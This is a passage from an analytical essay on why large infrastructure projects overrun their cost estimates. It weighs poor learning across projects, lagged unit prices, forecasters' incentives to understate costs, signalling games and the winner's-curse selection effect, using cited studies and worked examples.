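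Individual experience is therefore a weak safeguard against optimism about large projects, which makes the flat record weaker evidence of deception. Odds of nine to one in favour of deception assume that the chance of such a record is 90 percent if forecasters are deceptive and only 10 percent if they are honest optimists. If slow feedback and the planning fallacy raise the second figure to 50 percent, the odds fall to 1.8 to one (0.9 ÷ 0.5). The 50 percent is only a guess, and it should be lower if forecasters can learn from their colleagues' projects as well as their own.

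## Why lessons do not carry over from one project to the next

An engineer who sees the final cost of only seven tunnels in a career could still learn from the hundreds that other engineers have built. But that requires someone to keep each original estimate, record the final cost on the same basis, find out why the two differ and compare many projects. Forecasters then have to use the findings in their next estimates.

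### Missing records and unexplained gaps

The International Transport Forum's *Motorway Cost Estimation Review* (2018) found problems at nearly every one of these stages in Slovakia. The forum, an intergovernmental body that advises transport ministries, compared estimates with final costs for 18 motorway projects that opened by the end of 2016. Much of the detailed data was incomplete, and the reviewers could not check the forecasts of land costs. Slovakia also had no formal decision to build, so the reviewers agreed with officials to use as the baseline an estimate that the transport ministry approves early in planning.

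An agency also has to count the same things in the estimate and in the final cost. Suppose an estimate of £100 million includes £15 million for land, and the final account gives £102 million for construction alone. The overrun looks like 2 percent, but construction cost 20 percent more than the £85 million estimated for it.

Even an accurate total does not show why a project cost more than forecast. Swedish planners rarely put a cost on the changes they make to a design. According to Eliasson, final reports may attribute an increase to unforeseen circumstances or added work, but they also rarely give the cost of each. The next forecaster therefore cannot tell how much to allow for either.

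At least eight of the 18 Slovak projects changed substantially after the early estimate. Two shrank and at least six grew. The state motorway company struggled to tell how much of the growth came from filling in details of the original design and how much from extending the project's purpose.

Comparing many projects requires data in a common format, which agencies often lack. Eliasson writes that the Swedish Transport Administration checks its estimates against actual costs far less than it should, largely because comparable data are seldom available. Slovakia had no adequate database of past motorway prices. Building such a database is feasible, since the Flemish government in Belgium has built one online with unit prices for its roads, waterways and other public works.

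Slovak officials also ignored better information. Before inviting bids, engineers priced the detailed design, in one case with more than 3,000 separate items. But the law required officials to base the price they announced to bidders on the ministry's early estimate, which they had to revise only if the detailed design proved more expensive. In several cases they used the older, higher figure. In total, the winning bids were 33 percent below the announced prices, and the finished motorways cost 27 percent less than the early estimates.

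The Slovak estimates were too high, whereas most countries' are too low, and the error grew over the period. The International Transport Forum traces it mainly to excessive unit prices, which forecasters could not check against a record of past contracts. This is evidence that a large bias can persist even when nobody is understating costs to win approval. However, officials seldom get into trouble for finishing under budget, so some of those involved may not have been trying to be accurate. The Slovak case also doesn't explain why most countries underestimate costs.

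### What organisations overlook when they learn

Manufacturers' unit costs tend to fall as they make more of a product, and what one factory learns can help another. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, accept this evidence that organisations learn from repetition, but argue that the habits that help them learn also limit what they learn. To make sense of a confusing world, organisations divide their work among departments and concentrate on results that appear quickly and nearby. They therefore tend to neglect the long run and the larger system to which they belong.

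People learning from experience also tend to overlook failures. As people get better at their usual work, they fail less often, and Levinthal and March expect them to become overconfident when they try something different.

Learning in one part of an organisation can reduce the pressure to learn in another. If a road agency's site managers become skilled at rescuing underfunded projects, for example, its directors have less reason to ask why the budgets were too small, so the agency keeps producing low estimates.

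Levinthal and March add that people interpret the past politically, to assign or escape blame, and that staff turnover makes lessons hard to retain. A team that has overspent has an incentive to blame bad luck, and once its members have moved to other jobs, the project's records may contain no other explanation.

Their article is theoretical and contains no data on infrastructure estimates. It makes slow learning by honest organisations more plausible, but does not specify how slow that learning should be.

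### The Olympic Games

Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026) apply these ideas to the Olympics in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, the study that Percival summarised. They found reliable costs for only 23 of the 34 Games held between 1960 and 2024. For each, they compared the sports-related costs with the estimate in the city's bid, after removing inflation. All 23 went over the estimate, by 159 percent on average, and there was no lasting reduction in the overruns.

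They attribute this to the way the Games are organised. The International Olympic Committee owns the brand and sets the rules, but a temporary committee in the host city delivers the event and then disbands. The next host is usually in another country, with different laws, contractors and politics. A lesson from Barcelona has to be adapted before it is useful in Beijing, and by then many of the people who learned it have left. Ansar and colleagues argue that distance and time compound each other. This extends the theory of Levinthal and March, who were more concerned with neglect of the future and of the larger system than with physical distance and gaps between projects.

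The International Olympic Committee tries to pass on knowledge through manuals, debriefings and staff exchanges. Ansar and colleagues found many practical improvements, for example in crowd management and wheelchair seating. But a city knows it will host the Games only after winning the bid. What it learns from then on may reduce the final cost, but comes too late to correct the estimate in the bid.

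The overruns have varied a good deal over time. Grouping the figures in the study's appendix by date gives:

| Games | Number with data | Average overrun | Median overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1996 | 9 | 249% | 181% |
| 1998–2012 | 8 | 49% | 53% |
| 2014–2024 | 6 | 173% | 139% |

Every Olympic Games from Nagano in 1998 to London in 2012 overran its budget by 90 percent or less, while only two of the other 15 Games in the data did. If the 23 results were in random order, a run of eight or more overruns below 100 percent would occur about once in 800 shuffles. The run is less surprising than that figure suggests, because the 100 percent threshold was chosen after seeing the data. Still, organisers may have learned something for a while and then forgotten it, rather than never learning at all. Differences in how much the hosts had to build may also explain the run.

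Ansar and colleagues conclude that Olympic host cities are no better at keeping to their budgets than they were 64 years ago. Their data are too scattered to establish that. A straight line fitted to all 23 cost overruns falls by about 4 percentage points a year, just short of conventional significance (p ≈ 0.06). Most of that decline is due to Montreal, which overran by 720 percent in 1976. Without Montreal, the line falls by about 1.5 points a year, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.35).

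The record also has no data for any Summer Games between Montreal and Barcelona in 1992. The researchers suspect that the overruns of only 2 percent at Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018 may reflect how the hosts reported their costs. The Paris figure is an estimate from before the Games. Although the study is good evidence that very large overruns persisted, it only weakly supports the claim that forecasts did not improve.

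### Agencies that build all the time

Ansar and colleagues call the Olympics an extreme case. Sweden, by contrast, finished about 15 road and rail projects a year between 2004 and 2022, under one set of laws and mostly through the same agency. That agency doesn't disband after each project or wait four years to start another, so temporary organisers and distant hosts cannot explain why such an agency's early estimates are too low.

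Even a permanent organisation can fail to carry lessons from one project to the next. The head of a large property company told one of the researchers that it had been building since 1973, but with each new project "it feels as though we've never built anything before". The Slovak motorways were also part of a continuing national programme, but their cost estimates became less accurate.

Repeating a design may matter more than keeping the same organisation. Ansar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 181 NASA missions with 22 SpaceX missions. NASA has existed for decades but designs its missions individually, whereas SpaceX reuses a common platform. SpaceX's missions overran by only 1.1 percent on average. The two also differ in their incentives and in the kinds of mission they fly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

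Some infrastructure projects, like the Olympics, are run by different people each time. A city building its first metro may set up a new company, hire foreign consultants and let them all go when the line opens, so the next city has to start again with a new team. This could help explain why railways had larger cost overruns than roads in the 2002 sample, since most countries build roads far more often. But railways are also more complicated and may face stronger political pressure.

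### The belief that every project is unique

A forecaster with access to good records may still decide that the records are irrelevant. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg introduced the term "uniqueness bias" for planners' and managers' tendency to see their projects as one of a kind. New projects often use unusual designs or technology, which makes them seem more different from earlier projects than they are, so managers conclude that they have nothing to learn from others.

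In a later article, Flyvbjerg argued that people confuse what is new locally with what is new everywhere. A country's first high-speed railway may be unlike anything its engineers have built, but other countries have built many. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, likewise argues that projects are specific to their location but few are unique by global standards.

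A forecaster who believes that only very similar projects are comparable can rule out nearly all past projects, one reasonable-sounding step at a time. Suppose the forecaster has records of 200 tunnels and keeps only those in similar rock, then only those of similar length, then those under cities and finally those built under similar contracts. If each condition removes two thirds of the remaining tunnels, about 67 remain, then 22, then seven and finally two. The forecaster can learn almost nothing about the typical overrun from two tunnels, and so goes back to the details of the plan.

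It would also be a mistake to ignore all differences between projects. A forecaster who used the average overrun for roads to predict the cost of a railway would probably allow too little. The differences that matter are those that change the likely overrun. Unusual rock, for example, may greatly change a tunnel's cost per metre without changing how far tunnel estimates typically fall short.

Flyvbjerg cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others. He suggests that this belief may cause the poor performance by preventing learning. The pattern could also arise because unusual projects are harder to deliver and their managers correctly see them as unique. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need an independent measure of how unusual each project was.

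### Estimates built from old prices

Forecasters can consult past projects faithfully and still repeat the same error. *Systematic construction risk, cost estimation mechanism and unit price movements* (Makovšek, 2014) studied 36 Slovenian motorway projects completed between 1995 and 2007. Forecasters for these projects took their unit prices from a database of earlier bids, an approach the paper describes as dominant in most developed countries. The International Transport Forum's *Tackling systematic cost overruns in infrastructure projects* (2015), which summarises Makovšek's research, says such prices can be several years out of date.

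Take an invented agency that always uses prices three years old, in a country where construction prices rise by 4 percent a year. A kilometre of road cost £10 million in 2007:

| Year of estimate | Year of the prices used | Estimate per km (£m) | Actual cost per km at that year's prices (£m) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2007 | 10.00 | 11.25 | 12% |
| 2015 | 2012 | 12.17 | 13.69 | 12% |
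| 2020 | 2017 | 14.80 | 16.65 | 12% |

With prices rising 4 percent a year over three years, the overrun is 1.04³ − 1, or about 12 percent, every year. The agency keeps adding new contracts to its database, but prices have risen again by the time it uses them. An estimator with 30 years' experience who follows the method correctly gets the same result as a beginner.

An experienced estimator might notice the pattern and add 12 percent. That lesson holds while construction prices keep rising. If they then fell by 4 percent a year for three years, an estimate based on the old prices would already be too high, and adding 12 percent would make it worse. The road would cost about 21 percent less than estimated.

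A construction price index can remove the lag:

current price = old price × (index today ÷ index when the contractor set the old price)

If the index has risen from 100 to 112.5, the 2007 price of £10 million becomes £11.25 million and the overrun disappears. This works only if the index follows what contractors charge for that kind of work. An estimator who used general inflation of 2 percent a year instead would still be about 6 percent too low (1.04³ ÷ 1.02³). An index of wages and materials can also leave out changes in contractors' profit margins, which shrink when work is scarce. The International Transport Forum notes that planners try to adjust old prices but do not always succeed.

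Measuring overruns in constant prices does not necessarily remove the effect. If the agency labels its first estimate of £10 million "2010 prices", researchers will compare it with a final cost of £11.25 million in 2010 prices and find the same 12 percent overrun, unless they know that the estimate used prices from 2007.

The second part of Makovšek's explanation is that contractors may offer low unit prices to win the work, expecting to earn more from changes and extra claims later. In Slovakia, final costs exceeded the winning bids by 9 percent. If a database contains bids instead of the client's final payments, each new estimate repeats the shortfall, and no price index will correct it. Recording final payments would help if the agency could separate higher prices from additional work.

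In Makovšek's data, the estimating method explained almost half of the variance in cost performance between projects. That does not mean it caused half of the average overrun, which was about 19 percent on Slovenian roads of that period. A three-year lag could plausibly account for much of that overrun. But with prices rising at 4 percent a year, the lag would have to be more than nine years to produce by itself the 45 percent average overrun for railways in the 2002 sample.

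When costs fall, relying on old prices can also make forecasters look better than they are. Norway's road administration introduced public tendering for its construction work, which probably lowered costs. The International Transport Forum points out that estimates based on earlier prices would then have been too high for a time. Overruns would therefore have fallen even if forecasters had learned nothing.

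## Incentives to keep estimates low

A forecaster can know how far past estimates fell short and still submit a figure that is too low, because an accurate one might keep the project from going ahead. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002, mainly by ruling out other explanations, that forecasters had learned from experience to do this. A few researchers have tested the idea more directly by asking the people who made the estimates.

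### What forecasters have admitted

Martin Wachs, a planning professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects, and published his findings between 1986 and 1990. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that planners, engineers and economists repeatedly told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner admitted that he had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast for a local politician who wanted it approved.

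Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not say how many people Wachs interviewed, but they describe their own sample of 258 projects as 20 to 30 times larger than his, so he must have studied roughly 9 to 13 projects. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, but suggested that the abuse was "nearly universal". His interviews are good evidence that some forecasters misled funders on purpose, but he chose the cases himself, so they are little help in estimating how many did.

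Forecasters can lower an estimate without falsifying any calculation. An article in TR News, a transport research magazine, explained that a computer model will predict more passengers if its user assumes rapid growth in downtown jobs or slow growth in car ownership. Cost estimates also depend on assumptions about quantities, unit prices, inflation, overheads and contingencies. If a forecaster multiplies five such factors, each set 5 percent too low, the estimate will be 23 percent below the true cost (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The project will then overrun by 29 percent, even though no single assumption looks unreasonable.

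According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Wachs attributed 40 to 90 percent of the cost overruns to changes of scope, delays and inflation assumptions that were too low. A forecaster can deliberately choose a low inflation rate, so these causes don't rule out deception, but they also occur on projects with honest forecasts.

In *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992), the economist Don Pickrell examined eight American rail projects, nearly all of them the largest public investment their area had ever made. He pointed out that cities compete each year for a limited pot of federal grants, which rewards low estimates. But he also blamed poor planning and optimism among local officials. He thought the funding system gave officials little reason to look for accurate information, so an official could submit a low estimate and sincerely believe it.

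Under current US rules, a city gains from a low estimate only until it signs the grant agreement, because federal money does not cover later increases. The estimate for the Dulles extension doubled before the agreement, which fits this pattern, but ordinary growth in the design could also explain the increase.

Later interviews also found that competition for grants distorted forecasts. *Scaling the Summit* (Voulgaris, 2019) drew on 2016 interviews with 13 people from six transit agencies, three consulting firms and the Federal Transit Administration, who together had more than 300 years' experience. According to the American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA*, the study found that forecasters had a motive to overestimate ridership between 1990 and 2003, because there was too little federal money for all the projects. This evidence is about ridership rather than costs, but the same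 applicants forecast both.

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), published by Britain's Department for Transport, draws on interviews that Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi held with officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large transport projects. One local planner told them, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but said it was difficult to tell politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. A project manager said that most decent consultants reject obviously bad projects, but he thought many have an incentive to keep less clear cases alive because they need to make a profit.

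Flyvbjerg summarises these interviews in *Survival of the Unfittest* without giving the number of people interviewed, so readers cannot tell how many agreed. The admissions are also milder than the American ones. The British planner described keeping quiet about a budget that was too low, whereas the American planner had changed the figures himself. The interviewees generally praised the consultants' integrity, and the consultants said they emphasised benefits because their clients asked them to.

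### Low estimates as a way to save money

Some of the forecasters Wachs interviewed said they kept estimates low for the public's benefit. If contractors and managers know that £130 million is available, the argument goes, they will spend all of it. The economist Leonard Merewitz made a similar case in 1973, concluding that "keeping costs low is more important than estimating costs correctly".

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this a "noble lie" and reject it, because a falsely low estimate can lead a government to choose a project that isn't worth the money or is worse than an alternative. This is a strong reason not to give decision-makers the low figure, but it doesn't rule out giving it to contractors. A government could choose between projects using the accurate estimate, then set the project manager a tighter budget and keep the difference in reserve.

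### How approval can favour the worst projects

In *Survival of the Unfittest*, Flyvbjerg argues that competition for approval does more than encourage low estimates. He thinks it also selects the wrong projects, and he summarises the method that promoters use as a formula:

underestimated costs + overestimated benefits = funding

Suppose a government can afford one of two railways and chooses the one with the higher ratio of benefits to costs. The first promoter is honest, and the second has improved both figures (all amounts in £ million):

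| | Honest application | Flattering application |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the application | 100 | 80 |
| Benefits in the application | 150 | 160 |
| Ratio in the application | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Actual cost if built | 100 | 120 |
| Actual benefits if built | 150 | 120 |
| Actual ratio | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The government chooses the second railway, which overruns by 50 percent and is barely worth building. Nobody finds out that the first would have been better, because nobody builds it. One of the British interviewees said, "You are in, when you are in," describing approval as a test.

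Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, object that Flyvbjerg has no data on rejected projects. To show that approval favours the most misrepresented projects, he would have to compare the errors in successful and unsuccessful applications. They are right that he has not shown this, though the comparison would be difficult because nobody knows what an unbuilt railway would have cost. They suggest a more practical test, checking whether governments choose the projects with the best figures on paper. If governments often choose other projects, flattering figures cannot be the main reason for approval.

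Even if governments do choose this way, the selection effect could produce the same result without any deceit.

### Rail grants and road budgets

If competition for grants causes low estimates, overruns should be smaller where promoters do not compete. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why overruns are smaller on roads than on railways. Most American highway money goes to the states by formula, and each state's transport department then divides a roughly fixed budget among its roads. A low estimate for one road brings in no extra money, and the department has to cover any overrun from the budget for the others.

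Their figures for North America fit this explanation. The 19 railways overran by 40.8 percent on average and the 24 roads by 8.4 percent. The gap is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce, given how widely the overruns vary. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* cites a separate study of traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects, in which "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccuracy for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

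However, differences in complexity and experience could also explain the gap between railways and roads. A better comparison would keep the type of project the same and change only the funding, for example by comparing roads that an agency built with competitive grants to roads it built with its regular budget.

Traffic forecasts for roads do not fit the incentive explanation well. A promoter who underestimates costs to win approval should also overestimate benefits. Passenger numbers on railways were 51 percent below forecast on average, which fits this explanation. But according to Flyvbjerg, traffic on new roads was 9.5 percent higher than forecast. Deception therefore does not easily explain the 20 percent average cost overrun on roads. Neither does general optimism about the project, because it should also have made the traffic forecasts too high.

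### Why funders do not simply discount the estimates

If promoters learned that low estimates win approval, the people who approve projects should have learned to distrust those estimates. They may not act on that knowledge partly because they also gain from approval. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes a chain in which taxpayers rely on a state government, which relies on a local government, which relies on its planners and contractors. The state government is supposed to check the local government's figures, but its leaders want to be re-elected and may want to be remembered for a monument, so they have their own reasons to accept a low estimate.

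The Sydney Opera House is an extreme example. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars and had construction started before an election. He told his staff to make "such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The building opened in 1973 at a cost of 102 million dollars, about 1,400 percent over budget. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, later said that the announced budget was only an eighth of the real one. He had a reason to defend his father, who had taken the blame, but if he was right, the real budget was about 56 million dollars, the overrun was closer to 80 percent, and most of the reported overrun came from the low figure Cahill announced.

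The full cost of a project also becomes known long after the original estimate. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo give 10 to 15 years as the usual time from the start of planning to opening, compared with a typical electoral term of four years. A politician who supports a railway from the start would have to be in a third or fourth consecutive term to open it. By then, so many people have worked on the project that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the original estimate.

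Some funders do want accurate estimates. Flyvbjerg thought that parts of Britain's transport and finance ministries were interested in more realistic appraisals but had achieved little by the time of his interviews. Their difficulty is that knowing the average error does not reveal which applicants have understated their costs. Suppose three cities each plan a tram that will cost £130 million, and a ministry adds 30 percent to every estimate because that is the average overrun:

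| | Estimate submitted (£m) | Cost after the ministry adds 30% (£m) | Actual cost (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest city | 130 | 169 | 130 |
| Typical city | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Boldest city | 80 | 104 | 130 |

The ministry has corrected the typical estimate, but the city that understated its costs the most still ranks first. The city that submitted an honest estimate now looks far too expensive, so its officials have a strong reason to submit a lower figure next time.

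### When everyone knows the estimates are low

Suppose that all the cities behave like the typical one and the ministry knows it. A forecaster who expects a tram to cost £130 million has to write £100 million to be understood correctly, because the ministry adds 30 percent to every estimate and would read £130 million as £169 million. The ministry can't stop adding 30 percent, because it would then mistake trams that cost £130 million for trams that cost £100 million. Every tram therefore overruns its official estimate by 30 percent even though nobody is deceived about the cost, and this can continue indefinitely.

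Economists call this signal jamming. They apply the same reasoning to company managers who inflate this year's profits because investors already assume they do. The managers fool nobody, but any who stopped would look less successful than the rest.

A simple model shows what determines the size of the overrun. Let *g* be the promoter's gain from making a project look 1 percent cheaper. Understating the cost is risky, since the promoter may lose credibility or face a penalty, and the risk grows with the size of the understatement. If each further percentage point costs the promoter *k* times the understatement so far, the promoter keeps lowering the estimate until the gain from another point equals its cost:

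*g* = *k* × understatement, so understatement = *g* ÷ *k*

With *g* = 2.3 and *k* = 0.1, the promoter submits a figure 23 percent below the true cost, which is £100 million for the £130 million tram. The ministry's 30 percent does not appear in the formula because, whatever percentage the ministry adds, an estimate 1 percent lower still makes the tram look 1 percent cheaper, so the promoter has the same reason to lower it. If the government doubled the penalty to *k* = 0.2, the understatement would halve to 11.5 percent. The promoter would submit about £115 million, and the overrun would fall to 13 percent.

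In this model, forecasts can fail to improve even if everyone involved has learned from past projects. It is unclear whether the forecasters are lying, since they expect the ministry to read the figure correctly.

But some real funders clearly had not allowed for an overrun. Eurotunnel's share price more than tripled in the year and a half after its public offering, then fell by two thirds when cost overruns emerged. Shareholders who had expected the overruns would have had much less reason to sell. The model is more plausible for a transport ministry that deals with the same cities every year than for people buying shares in a single tunnel.

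### A game between a government and a contractor

If only some applicants understate their costs, a funder may accept estimates knowing that some are misleading, because it can't tell which ones. *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) models this for a government that invites contractors to bid for a road. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other must act on it without knowing whether it is true.

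Here the contractor knows whether it can build the road for a low price, L, and chooses whether to bid low or high. The government does not know, but it does know the proportion of contractors who can, γ. If the government accepts a low bid from a contractor who can't build at that price, it pays an overrun, C, as well. The contractor gains from winning the work at either price, partly because each finished project improves its reputation. If the road is worth I to the government and every contractor bids low, the government's average gain from accepting a bid is

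I − L − C × (1 − γ)

Suppose a road is worth £120 million to the government. Half of the contractors can build it for £100 million, and the other half would overrun that price by £30 million, which the government would have to pay. If they all bid £100 million, the government gains £5 million on average by accepting (120 − 100 − 30 × 0.5). It would reject a bid of £130 million because that is more than the road is worth, so contractors who can't build for £100 million bid £100 million anyway. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, meaning that all the contractors make the same bid and the government can't tell from the bids which of them will overrun. The government expects half of its roads to overrun, but it is right to build them because it still gains on average.

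Cantarelli and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to make the contractor pay part of any overrun. If winning the contract is worth £6 million to the contractor, bidding low becomes unprofitable only when it is liable for more than a fifth of the £30 million overrun. But a contractor who carries this risk may save money by lowering the quality of the work, or may protect itself by bidding far too high. The second remedy is to score bidders on their past performance, which helps the government pick out the able ones when all of them bid low. This suits contractors who bid often, but a city applying for its first metro has no past performance to score.

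The game shows that overruns can persist even if both sides are rational, but it is not evidence that contractors or promoters behave this way. Its inventors started partly from the learning argument. The game covers contractors who bid after the government has decided to build, but most large studies measure overruns from an earlier estimate. Contractors' low bids can therefore explain those overruns only indirectly, for example if forecasters take prices from old bids.

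### What the admissions can prove

Researchers have much better evidence that incentives to understate costs exist than that most forecasters act on them. A consultant who chose a low inflation rate may not remember whether it seemed reasonable or just convenient. People may also deny a deliberate understatement to protect their careers, or blame political pressure to excuse an honest mistake.

People have reasons to deny lying, so Flyvbjerg can reasonably treat the few confessions as a sign that many more planners lied. Osland and Strand call this a "hermeneutics of suspicion", which means interpreting people by always looking for a hidden selfish motive. They point out that if nobody had confessed, a suspicious researcher could have concluded that the planners were lying to the interviewers too. If both confession and denial count as evidence for a theory, interviews can't test it. They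 also argue that some planners' admissions of misrepresentation do not show that it is the main cause of overruns.

Osland and Strand find it odd that Flyvbjerg treats all planners as opportunists under the same pressure to lie, yet recommends better incentives as a cure. Incentives already differ between countries and agencies, so if they matter, a good study would use those differences. Osland and Strand find little support in Norway for the idea that planners' manipulation gets projects approved. Politicians there are involved at every stage and often ignore the planners' analyses, so planners have little to gain by falsifying them.

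A lack of influence might make planners less careful about accuracy. A researcher who interviewed 29 travel forecasters in the United States and Canada found that those who thought their work had little effect on policy were the most likely to bias their forecasts. If the decision has already been made, forecasters may see no harm in giving the client the desired number. This is still misrepresentation, but they aren't doing it to get the project approved.

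Sweden is another difficult case for the incentive explanation. A national agency plans most large road and rail projects there, and it has less to gain from a low estimate than a city that wants one tram line, because an overrun on one project leaves less money for its others. Yet early Swedish estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average. Deception may account for some of this, since towns and regions lobby for their own projects and the agency's project managers want theirs built. But the incentive to estimate low, which is strong in an American grant competition, is probably too weak in Sweden to explain most of the increase.

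### Optimism and deception together

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* treats the two causes as complementary. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo expect honest optimism where people have poor opportunities to learn, because similar decisions are rare and the results are slow or ambiguous. They expect deception where the person making the forecast and the person relying on it have different interests. It becomes more likely if the forecaster knows more than the funder, if responsibility is unclear, or if the forecaster will have moved on before the results arrive. A cautious funder can also encourage it, since applicants then have to play down the risks. Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

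| | Good opportunities to learn | Poor opportunities to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster gains from accuracy** | Few errors, as in weather forecasts | Mostly optimism, as in new businesses |
| **Forecaster gains from distortion** | Mostly deception, as in release dates for computer games | Both, as in railways and one-off concert halls |

Entrepreneurs who own most of their company have nobody else to deceive with an optimistic forecast, yet about a third of them consider success certain. More than 80 percent of such ventures fail. Games companies release new titles often enough to know how long the work takes, but they keep announcing dates they will miss, because an early date discourages customers from buying a rival's game.

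The three researchers think deception contributes more than optimism to low estimates on the largest public projects, such as the Channel Tunnel and the Sydney Opera House. They base this on well-known cases rather than a measurement, and famous failures may involve more politics than ordinary large projects do. Their comparison of chemical plants separates the two causes better. Under similar incentives, the same companies make more accurate forecasts for plants with familiar processes than for plants with new ones. The difference probably comes from experience, although a new process would be harder to forecast even for someone with no bias.

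Optimism and deception can affect the same estimate. Suppose a tram will cost £130 million, an engineer expects £115 million, and the city believes it must submit an estimate of £100 million to win a grant. If the grant competition ended, the city could submit the engineer's figure, and the overrun would fall from 30 to 13 percent. But if the competition continued and the engineer learned from experience to forecast £130 million correctly, the city would still submit £100 million, and the published overrun would remain 30 percent.

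## How honest estimates can still produce overruns

Optimism and deception make an estimate too low before anyone chooses the project. Overruns can also come from how projects are chosen, or from a few extremely expensive projects, even if every forecaster is honest and not optimistic.

### Choosing the project that looks cheaper

Suppose a government can build one of two bridges, and each would really cost £100 million. Forecasters estimate each bridge separately, and every estimate is equally likely to be £80, £100 or £120 million, so the estimates are right on average. The government builds the bridge with the lower estimate.

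The two estimates can combine in nine equally likely ways. In five of them at least one bridge has an estimate of £80 million, in three the lower estimate is £100 million, and in one both are £120 million. The average accepted estimate is therefore

(5 × 80 + 3 × 100 + 1 × 120) ÷ 9 ≈ £91 million

The bridge still costs £100 million, so over many such choices the government spends about 10 percent more than the estimates. The gap grows if more bridges compete for the money:

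| Bridges competing | Average estimate for the bridge built (£m) | Spending above the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 91 | 10% |
| 3 | 87 | 15% |
| 10 | 80 | 24% |

These percentages compare total spending with total estimates. Most studies instead average the overruns of individual projects. This gives a higher figure, 12 percent for two bridges, because an error of £20 million is a larger share of an £80 million estimate than of a £120 million one. By that measure, even a government considering only one bridge would record an average overrun of about 3 percent.

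*The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1986) showed that, under certain conditions, even unbiased cost estimates produce overruns when people use them to choose projects, and that greater uncertainty makes the overruns larger. The title refers to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The paper also reported that overruns were almost as large and common on private "first of a kind" projects as on defence contracts, so overruns don't seem to require a government client.

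### A general model of the choice

In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) used the idea to challenge Flyvbjerg directly. In their model, X is a project's actual payoff and Y is its predicted payoff, which depends on X and a random error. The payoff can be any measure that influences the decision, such as the benefit-cost ratio. The predictions are right on average across all candidate projects. A project is more likely to go ahead if Y is high compared with a threshold, *c*, but other factors, such as local politics, can also affect the decision.

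A cost estimate that is too low makes Y too high, so cost overruns appear in the model as disappointing payoffs. Eliasson and Fosgerau state four propositions:

1. Among the projects that go ahead, the predicted payoff is higher than the actual payoff on average.
2. Raising the threshold makes this gap larger.
3. If the prediction is simply the actual payoff plus a random error, the gap is smaller for projects with higher actual payoffs.
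4. If the prediction rises with the actual payoff, the projects that go ahead have higher actual payoffs on average than a random candidate, and raising the threshold increases this advantage.

Among candidates with an actual payoff of 100, only those whose predictions are at least 10 too high pass a threshold of 110. The errors average zero across all these candidates, but every project that passes has a positive error. If the threshold rises to 120, only projects with errors of at least 20 pass, so the average gap between predicted and actual payoff grows. With no threshold, every project passes and the average gap is zero.

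Eliasson and Fosgerau then extend this reasoning from one level of payoff to all levels, which requires a stronger assumption than the one they state. The predictions must be right on average at each level of actual payoff, not only across all candidates. A cautious forecaster might move every prediction towards the average for that type of project, underrating the best projects and overrating the worst. These errors also average zero across all candidates, but if the forecaster moves the predictions by the right amount, choosing the best-looking projects produces no gap.

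A higher threshold can also shrink the gap if a few projects are far better than the rest. For example, 90 projects might be worth nothing and ten worth £100 million each, with normally distributed estimation errors that have a standard deviation of £10 million. At a threshold of £10 million, about 14 worthless projects pass, all of them overrated. At £50 million, almost none do, and the errors on the ten good projects average about zero. The selection effect is therefore likely in ordinary conditions but not inevitable, although Eliasson and Fosgerau describe it as "bound to arise".

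### A simulation with Swedish projects

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used the 461 road and rail investments considered for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. Nobody knows what the unbuilt projects would have cost, so the researchers treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors by computer to create predictions, picked the 100 projects with the highest predicted ratio of benefits to costs, and compared their predicted values with the true ones. They repeated this 20 times for each size of error.

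When costs and benefits typically differed from the predictions by about 30 percent (a standard deviation of 0.3), the chosen projects overran by about 15 percent on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they overran by about 30 percent. Benefits fell short by similar amounts.

More competition made the errors larger, as expected. The researchers enlarged the pool to 4,610 candidates by copying the original list and set the standard deviation at 0.4. When only a tenth of the candidates could go ahead, cost estimates for the chosen projects were almost 40 percent too low and benefit estimates were almost 30 percent too high. A survey they cite found average overruns of 0 to 50 percent in 21 studies of real projects, so the simulated errors are realistic in size.

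In the 2002 sample, the overruns had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. At that spread, interpolating between the simulation's two main results would give an overrun of roughly 20 percent from selection alone, compared with the 28 percent that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl observed. This probably overstates the effect of selection, because the simulation treats all the scatter as error in the estimates, while on real projects some of it comes from later events that could not have influenced the choice. Suppose both bridges have an estimate of £100 million, and after the government has picked one, a strike adds £20 million to its cost or a mild winter saves £20 million. Either event moves the final cost away from the estimate, but the government could not have favoured the bridge with the strike, because the strike was not reflected in the estimates.

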